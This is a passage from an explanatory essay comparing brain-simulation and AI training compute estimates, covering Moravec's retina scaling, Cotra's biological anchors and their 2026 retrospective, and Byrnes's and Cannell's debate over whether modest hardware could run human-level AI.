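A stronger test is whether the network can learn to perform tasks. *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* trained a version of Billeh's network with 51,978 point neurons and found that it could then perform several visual tasks and tolerated noise well. So point neurons with cortex-like wiring are enough for such tasks. But ordinary artificial networks can do them too, and the result doesn't show whether active dendrites would have made learning easier or reduced the number of neurons needed.

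Some experiments need models with more biological detail. *Multiscale model of primary motor cortex circuits* describes a detailed simulation of more than 10,000 neurons and 30 million synapses in the part of the mouse cortex that controls movement. The simulation includes input from neurons that release noradrenaline, and it accurately predicted how activity changes between rest and movement and the effect of a drug that blocks noradrenaline receptors. A model without noradrenaline couldn't predict the drug's effect. This is a reason to include noradrenaline, but not necessarily to divide each neuron into compartments, because the effect might also appear in point neurons whose excitability changes with the noradrenaline level.

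Predicting brain activity doesn't require a model of neurons. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice watching films. It predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films, although the researchers gave it no information about how the neurons were connected. Such a network can be useful to neuroscientists, but its success is little evidence of which parts of a neuron a brain needs.

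### Size and demonstrated function

The largest simulations have had the least to show in the way of behavior. The table compares four of them with the fly model.

| Simulation | Neuron model | Neurons | Synapses | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain (Shiu, 2024) | Point | 127,400 | 50 million | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Part of rat cortex (Blue Brain, 2024) | Compartmental | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | Background activity and responses to simulated whisker movements |
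| Mouse cortex (Fugaku supercomputer, 2025) | Compartmental | about 9 million | 26 billion | Activity throughout the cortex, but no behavior |
| Human-sized cerebellum (Yamazaki, 2021) | Point | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Firing rates during a reflexive eye movement |
| Human-sized brain (Lu, 2024) | Point | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Brain-scan signals during a visual task |

Blue Brain's developers had no complete wiring map, so they placed model neurons in a simulated volume, connected them where their branches came close together, and removed connections until the density matched measurements. Critics such as the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the resulting wiring is realistic only statistically. A real circuit may depend on exactly which neurons connect, as the fly models do.

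The Fugaku simulation, by a Japanese team working with the Allen Institute, showed that a supercomputer can run compartmental neurons on the scale of a whole mouse cortex. This removes one practical objection to detailed models. The simulation didn't test whether the detail was necessary, because it produced no behavior to compare with that of a simpler version.

The human-sized brain simulation by Wenlian Lu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had 86 billion neurons, as many as a person, but it couldn't hold a conversation or even control a body, so a neuron count can be a poor guide to ability. Nobody has a map of the synapses in a human brain, so the team estimated the connections from brain scans, which Schons notes were of one of the researchers. The simulated activity had a correlation of 0.75 with real scan signals across the cortex, but the team had adjusted the model to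 match those signals. They also trained it to predict how people would rate the emotional content of images, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.655 with the actual ratings. A much smaller artificial network could probably predict the ratings too.

The Fudan simulation shows that running this many simple neurons is possible. It used 14,012 GPUs and ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. The cerebellum simulation, on Japan's older K computer, ran 578 times slower than real time.

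### Memory and communication

Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements of brain emulation "radically uncertain", mainly because nobody knows how much detail it needs. To get a rough range, they worked out two cases. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons. The other uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. Neither includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term learning, so a person simulated this way couldn't form new memories.

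In both cases, a worm or fly brain fits on one modern GPU. A mouse brain needs a small cluster, and a human brain needs a large one, comparable to those that train the biggest AI models. The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, gives these figures for the two mammals:

| Brain | Memory | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 1 to 2 terabytes | 5 × 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Human | 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes | about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |

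The human figure is a hundred times the top of Carlsmith's range. Much of the difference probably comes from updating synapses at every time step instead of only when spikes arrive. Updating 10¹⁴ synapses every tenth of a millisecond, at 10 FLOP each, takes 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which matches the human figure. The full report gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a mouse, 50 to 100 times less than the website. A different assumption about updates could explain that gap too.

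Memory use is harder to reduce, because a synapse takes up memory even when no spikes arrive. The Fudan simulation's GPUs had 16 gigabytes each, or about 224 terabytes in total. That is less than 5 bytes for each of its 47.8 trillion synapses, even if the neurons needed none. A real brain has at least twice as many synapses, and perhaps 20 times as many.

Reading a model's data fast enough can take more chips than storing it. Suppose a human brain model takes up 1,000 terabytes and the program reads all of it for every tenth of a millisecond simulated. Running in real time then requires reading 10¹⁹ bytes per second. Nvidia's V100 has 32 gigabytes of memory and can read about 9 × 10¹¹ bytes per second from it, so about 31,000 V100s could store the model, but reading it that fast would take about 11 million. If the program instead reads a synapse's data only when a spike arrives, once per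 second on average, it has to read 10¹⁵ bytes per second. About 1,100 chips could read that much at top speed, so storage becomes the limit again.

In practice the chips would fall well short of top speed, because spikes arrive at scattered places in memory. The chips also have to send spikes to one another, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the speed of connections between chips has grown only 1.4-fold every two years, compared with 1.6-fold for memory and threefold for computing. Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than computing speed. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, has about 42,000 times the computing speed that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

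All these figures are for running a model whose settings are already known. Zanichelli and colleagues don't estimate how much computation finding the settings takes, because that depends too much on the model, the data and the method. Shiu's team had to find one number, after other scientists had spent years mapping the wiring. Nobody has mapped the wiring of a human brain, and no existing method can record the activity of more than a tiny fraction of its neurons.

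## What AI systems show about the computation needed

Copying a human brain would take wiring data that nobody has. Engineers can avoid that problem by writing an ordinary program that does the same job as one part of the brain, counting the program's operations and scaling the count up to the whole brain. This method ignores dendrites, molecules and everything else inside that part, so it doesn't depend on how simple a neuron is.

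### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known estimate of this kind, using the retina. The calculation in Moravec (1998), *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, has three steps:

- About a million nerve fibers leave the retina, and each reports edges or motion in one patch of the image about ten times per second. That makes 10⁷ detections per second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10⁹ per second for the whole retina.
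- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would need 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

That leaves only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. He explained that his figure is for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Simulating the cells themselves takes far more computation. A web forum thread, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 article in *Byte* magazine by John Stevens, who estimated that a Cray supercomputer would take at least several minutes to simulate a hundredth of a second in one retinal cell. At that rate, simulating the one cell in real time would have taken more than ten thousand Crays, while Moravec's program for the entire retina needed ten at most.

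The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the whole brain. In the 1980s Moravec scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ operations per second. He later scaled by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10¹⁴ (Moravec 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). With the neuron counts in his 1998 chapter (10⁸ in the retina and 10¹¹ in the brain), scaling by the number of neurons would give only 10¹².

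The estimate depends even more on what one thinks the retina does. Moravec credited it with detecting edges and motion. The networks that Batty and Maheswaranathan trained to reproduce the responses of real retinal cells use 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s for each cell that sends signals to the brain. A million such cells would require 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Multiplying by 100,000, Moravec's factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain, gives 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

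Carlsmith and others have applied the method to the visual cortex, using programs that recognize objects in pictures. Suppose such a program uses 10¹⁰ FLOP per picture and handles ten pictures per second, or 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The visual cortex makes up about 18 percent of the cortex, so if the program did everything the visual cortex does, the whole cortex would need about 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. But the visual cortex also judges distances, follows moving objects and helps guide the hands. If recognizing objects takes up only 1 percent of its capacity, the estimate rises to about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and if it takes up 0.1 percent, to about 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nobody has measured that percentage, so the estimate rests mostly on a guess.

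An estimate based on chess would be much lower than one based on vision. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, quotes Paul Christiano's remark that playing chess much better than a person takes a brain far smaller than an insect's. Byrnes's rough figures support this, since a superhuman chess network has fewer than 50 million parameters and a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Engineers tend to succeed first at tasks that suit computers, so estimates based on those successes are probably too low for the rest of what the brain does.

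### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. She also estimated when somebody could afford to train it. Her report used six biological comparisons, which she called "biological anchors."

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (Carlsmith's central figure) for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, uses

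10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This would be enough for a machine that learned as efficiently as a person and started with whatever useful organization a newborn's brain has.

Three neural-network anchors assume that machines learn less efficiently. Cotra allowed the finished model ten times the brain's computation, or 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She then extrapolated from existing networks to estimate how many training examples a model that large would need, which comes to about 10¹³. The total also depends on how long the model has to run before it can learn how well it did:

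training computation = FLOP/s × seconds per example × number of examples

A prediction of the next word can be checked almost at once, but a scientist may wait a year to find out whether a research plan was good. Cotra's three versions cover short, medium and long waits.

The genome anchor treats the human genome as what training must learn. It uses about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of DNA, but each trial is long because a genome's success depends on how the animal's life turns out. For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated all the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons appeared. Nearly all of it took place in nematodes, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*.

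The table shows what round numbers give for each anchor. Cotra herself used wide ranges.

| Anchor | Assumption | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain running for 32 years | 10²⁴ |
| Neural network, short | One second per example | 10²⁹ |
| Neural network, medium | One hour per example | 4 × 10³² |
| Neural network, long | One year per example | 3 × 10³⁶ |
| Genome | One year-long trial per parameter | 2 × 10³² |
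| Evolution | All animal nervous systems | 10⁴¹ |

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt checked the last figure by taking the total energy that the Earth has received from the sun and converting it to FLOP at the rate of a human brain or body. Their upper limits were 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. The check is not very strong, because the conversion rate depends on an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s. It also does not address a criticism they had hoped to pursue, that rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' surroundings as well as their brains.

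Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural-network anchors. She then projected how fast spending would rise, chips would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. She estimated the chance of transformative AI at more than 10 percent by 2036, 50 percent by around 2050 and about 80 percent by 2100. In 2022 she changed the 50 percent date to 2040.

### The largest training runs

The research institute Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime anchor. Epoch also reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025), the largest data center at the time could repeat GPT-4's training more than 20 times a month. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so that data center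 could perform a human lifetime's 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two hours.

Companies rarely disclose these figures, and some recent models may have used more than Grok 4. But the most capable models don't always use the most computation. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, as the Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov pointed out there that the largest Claude models may still have used more, since Anthropic's statement covers only "most" of them.

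The models trained with this much computation can do a lot, but not everything a skilled person can. The research group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, where length is the time a person would need. By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. *My picture of the present in AI* describes the original version of the test as mostly saturated, meaning that its tasks have become too easy to show the best models' limits.

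AI systems do worse on real work that has no ready-made test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch's October study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

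Epoch's standard is demanding, and many capable people would fail it too. But if AGI has to cover the work of specialists, these models don't yet qualify. GPT-4 used 20 times as much computation in training as the lifetime anchor and was clearly not an AGI, so the anchor was too low for the methods people had.

The higher anchors are harder to judge because Cotra stated them for the algorithms of 2020. By one estimate, better algorithms have since made each FLOP of training about three times as useful every year. Grok 4 came out in 2025, so its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁶ × 3⁵, or 10²⁹ FLOP, with 2020 methods. This matches the short neural-network anchor, which is roughly where one would expect, using Cotra's method, models that do many human tasks well but fail at some long ones. The match may be partly luck, since a rate of two instead of three would make the result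 about eight times smaller, and a rate of four would make it about four times larger.

### What it takes to run a model

Running a trained model takes much less computation than these training runs. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so at 2 FLOP per parameter it uses 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. Companies don't publish the sizes of their strongest current models. A model that used a trillion parameters for every token and wrote 100 tokens per second, many times faster than a person talks, would need 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure for the brain.

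The comparison is somewhat biased in the machine's favor. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a hard task may require running several copies for hours. A person also sees, moves and keeps learning while working. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that skilled intellectual work needs anywhere near the 10²¹ FLOP/s that some detailed neuron models imply.

Hardware is also plentiful. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform up to about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a mind at human speed, that site could in principle run 700,000 of them with the right software. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions an upper estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models. Such totals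 assume that the chips stay busy, which memory often prevents. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 index that rates hardware for running models by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Prices also reflect cheaper chips, competition and profit margins, so they don't measure computation directly. But chips haven't improved anywhere near ninefold in a year, so much of the drop must come from better software and from smaller models that can do what larger models did before.

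### Why the forecast was too late

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. By then most people in the debate expected AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, so a date in the 2050s looked late. Alexander relied on John Crox's comparison of Epoch's data with the forecast and with a 2023 update by Tom Davidson.

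Cotra's forecasts for spending and the price of computation were close, but the forecast for algorithms was too low. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 200 percent. Combined with a few smaller errors, this put the forecast growth of "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how well the algorithms use it, at 3.6-fold per year instead of 10.7-fold. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of almost 700. When Crox put the new rates into Davidson's model, its date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

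Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 a network could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less training computation. The requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, because researchers could work directly on a fixed image test but nobody could yet test ideas on a transformative model. Later research suggested that progress was instead faster on hard tasks, where researchers hadn't yet found the easy improvements.

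It is hard to say exactly what a rate like "threefold per year" measures. Estimating it requires finding an old model and a new one with the same ability and comparing their training computation. Most tests become too easy within a few years, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical method to place many tests and models on a single scale. The result still depends on the models chosen. If a company trains a model with more computation than it needs, the next model to match it will look like a great advance in algorithms.

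A single number for effective compute also hides a change in how models improve. A model's pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text before the later stages of training. The figures in IT之家's report come from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who compared this loss with Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
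|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 came mostly from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and teaches it to reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning added more ability than a larger round of pretraining did, but it isn't purely a gain in efficiency, because it also takes computation, both in training and whenever the model answers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports Epoch's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining computation than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT had used much more than the one before it.

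Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capability index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of recent progress. Progress may speed up further if AI does more of the research. In November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was hard to tell how much of this was due to AI (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Any estimate of the computation needed for AGI therefore applies to a particular year's algorithms.

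### Whether the brain is a guide at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, thought the method was unsound. In a dialogue published in 2021, he argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that you can't usefully estimate one's needs from the other's. The brain runs on about 20 watts, for example, but nobody would infer that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He objected to the evolution anchor on the same grounds, because people design programs by having ideas, which evolution can't do. He also doubted that Cotra's figures for parameters and examples would describe the first AGI, which might not be entirely a neural network.

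In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, read the anchors as soft upper limits. He argued that if training a huge network by brute force would work, then by the time anyone can afford to do it, someone will probably have built AGI, either that way or more cheaply. A completely new approach would lower the true figure, which is consistent with an upper limit. Karnofsky said he would take power consumption seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more watts and had begun to show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's level of consumption. He thought computation did follow that pattern, and that people could use it at least as intelligently as evolution had.

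This is a good defense of the anchors as upper limits, but it assumes that brute force would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT trained with the methods of 2021 would level off not far above GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to a GPT probably would succeed, given decades of further improvements. A commenter on his reply suggested that suitable training data might run out before computation does. Text was unusually convenient because people had already written so much of it, but nobody has a comparable supply of examples of year-long research projects.

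The evidence so far slightly favors Karnofsky on this point. Language models went far beyond GPT-3 without a new kind of network. But between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, while pretraining improved little, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Alexander considers this a modest change in the trend and thinks the paradigm change Yudkowsky expected hasn't happened. Critics of the retrospective reply that Yudkowsky had warned about exactly this, a new way to turn computation into ability. The same facts can support either view because the disagreement is about degree.

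Alexander also defends the unlikely anchors by arguing that the highest and lowest cancel out, so removing them barely changes the forecast. This is a weak defense, because if a total made up mostly of worms has no bearing on the problem, balancing it against another doubtful number doesn't make it relevant. The better argument is that the model gives a reasonable date, 2030, once someone corrects its rate of algorithmic progress. But nobody will know whether that date is right until AGI arrives or the year passes without it.

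When OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models in November 2026, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Researchers can forecast fairly well how much a given amount of computation will improve a model's predictions of text, but they have no similar rule for how much computation a model needs to referee a paper or invent a training method. A figure in FLOP therefore doesn't indicate a level of intelligence without some further comparison.

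### Estimates that existing hardware is ample

Some people think a single ordinary computer would be enough for human-level AI. Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers, which performed about a million operations per second, could support it and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably write a human-level program for a 286, a processor from 1982, and that human programmers might eventually manage it on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes found no written argument for the 286 claim and thinks the machine's 16 megabytes of memory could not hold enough knowledge. Another critic objected that a 286 would be too slow to perform even a few operations on each pixel of a video feed.

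Byrnes makes a more careful case for 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming computer from early 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AGI at human speed. He requires the AGI to be as capable as the scientist John von Neumann, but allows researchers about three years to make the program efficient after they learn how to write one.

Byrnes starts with Carlsmith's count of spikes arriving at synapses. He prefers the lower figures, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ per second, and allows 1 FLOP for each spike. He would then divide by something like 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly instead of simulating the neurons that carry it out. He admits that he doesn't justify the 100, but he offers an analogy from video games. The Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Emulating it perfectly took a computer a thousand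 times faster, while rougher emulators had run the same games well enough on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes keeps 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a conservative upper limit, which is slightly more than the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s that an RTX 4090 graphics card performs.

Memory is the more surprising part. Byrnes first estimated that an adult's brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of useful information, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse:

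- He guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and would still contain 100 times as much knowledge of language and facts as any person. A person's share is then about 1 gigabyte.
- He thought that about a tenth of the cortex stores this kind of knowledge, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes.

In 2024 Byrnes raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized some 9,000 books. Their text alone might take up 3 gigabytes. Byrnes says the change makes little difference to his conclusion, but it makes using a single graphics card less plausible. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so 100 gigabytes would need at least five cards or constant loading of data from elsewhere.

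The strongest criticism came from Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher who also expects AGI to need only modest computation. He argued that because the brain's connections are sparse, a graphics card, which works fastest on full tables of numbers, would mostly multiply by zero. He estimated the real requirement at about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program that skipped the zeros would have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes per second from memory, which would take a hundred RTX 4090 cards, since each can fetch 10¹². He also argued that compressing the brain's information, as Byrnes proposes, would save memory only by increasing computation, because compressed information usually takes more work to read.

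Byrnes replied that if the brain's many synapses saved computation, the brain should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3 does. He compared 0.3 seconds of activity in the language areas, about 3 × 10¹² FLOP, with one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3, which he put at 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and concluded that GPT-3 was ten times more efficient. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter, the two passes take about 10¹² FLOP, which cuts the advantage to about a factor of three. The comparison also assumes that producing one token is like having one thought, and it is too rough to settle the matter. Cannell's objection about memory seems right for any program that keeps the brain's layout, but nobody knows whether a program could do without that layout.

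Byrnes says his greatest worry is that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and will use brute force instead. When the forecasting site Metaculus asked how much computation an AI that matches people would need, the median forecast from 108 people was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, several thousand times his figure. The forecasters may be imagining enlarged versions of current models, while Byrnes may be imagining a program that nobody has written. The least computation known to be enough for a task need not be the minimum. For example, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by Lance Fortnow, describes how OpenAI in October 2026 refuted the standard hypothesis that the steps needed to solve 3-SAT, a famous logic problem, grow exponentially with its size. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

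### Learning from less data

People learn from far less data than machines do, which affects the computation needed to train a model more than the computation needed to run it. Somebody who heard or read 150 words a minute for eight hours a day would take in about 500 million words in 20 years. Karpathy's $800 chatbot, a weak model, trained on 38 billion tokens, more than 50 times as much text. Training Grok 4 took as much computation as a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in 16,000 years.

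Byrnes compares the computation needed to learn a job with the computation needed to do it for a year. Raising a child to be a competent engineer at age 20 takes about 20 times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, Karnofsky had estimated that training might take several hundred million times as much computation as a year of work by the finished model, a ratio about ten million times higher than the human one. He got this figure by extrapolating language models to much larger sizes, so it may never apply to a real system.

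One explanation, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is that a brain as large as ours would benefit from millions of years of learning but dies long before that. On this view people are undertrained, and a machine that isn't going to die can make better use of its size. Byrnes thinks there is some truth in this but doubts that it explains most of the gap, partly because people's skills often stop improving well before old age. Cannell suggests that the brain can learn from little data because it has so many synapses. He estimates that the language areas use about 10²² FLOP in a lifetime, compared with 3 × 10²³ for training GPT-3. This 30-fold difference in computation is much smaller than the difference in data. Evolution must also have contributed something, such as inborn drives that direct a child's attention.

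If a machine could learn as efficiently as a person and needed only Byrnes's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 32 years of learning would take 10²³ FLOP, a third of what GPT-3 used in 2020. The data center that Lee described could do that much computation thousands of times in a month. Byrnes concludes that people could then train an AGI, as well as run one, on hardware too common to monitor. But today's methods need much more data than a child does, and knowing how little computation a better method might use doesn't help anyone find it.
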